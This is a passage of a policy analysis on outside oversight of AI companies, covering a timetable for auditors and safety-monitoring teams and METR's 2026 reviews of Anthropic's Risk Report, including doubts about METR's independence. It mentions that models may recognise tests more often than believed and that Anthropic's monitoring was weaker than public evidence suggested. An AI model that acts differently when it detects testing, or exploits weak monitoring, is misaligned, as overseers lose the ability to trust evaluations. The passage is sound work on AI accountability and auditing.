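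By 31 December, each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to have an independent committee of its board check whether it is keeping its promises.

The timetable sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a company could meet it with a signed contract and no audit. As in Hadfield and Clark's model, the companies hire their own checkers, but here a checker that is too lenient has no government licence to lose. The auditors are also due to start before the minimum standards are, so at first they may have to audit companies against the companies' existing policies.

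The commitment could still bring in a good deal of outside information if the contracts let auditors draw a random sample of unflagged cases and publish the results without the company's approval. Auditors could then estimate what the enforcer misses, which they cannot do if they receive only the flagged cases or a summary of them.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's recent work shows how much an outside checker's access matters. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. METR assessed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

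Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

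The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could assess the company's argument but could not search its data for evidence missing from the argument. However, the internal version contained examples that the public one did not, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after the company's feedback but none of its conclusions.

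Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors in the argument, but it can't replace an outside reader because it is one of the systems being assessed.

METR had much more access for a November review of a different section, on the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A second opinion is especially useful on this point because a company has an interest in how it interprets such a threshold.

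Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this job. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

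METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it can't be critical. Besides the October criticisms, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR can publish its disagreement, but it can't make Anthropic retrain a model, fix a monitor or keep granting access. A law guaranteeing outside evaluators access would solve part of that problem, and a regulator with the power to act on their findings could address the rest.
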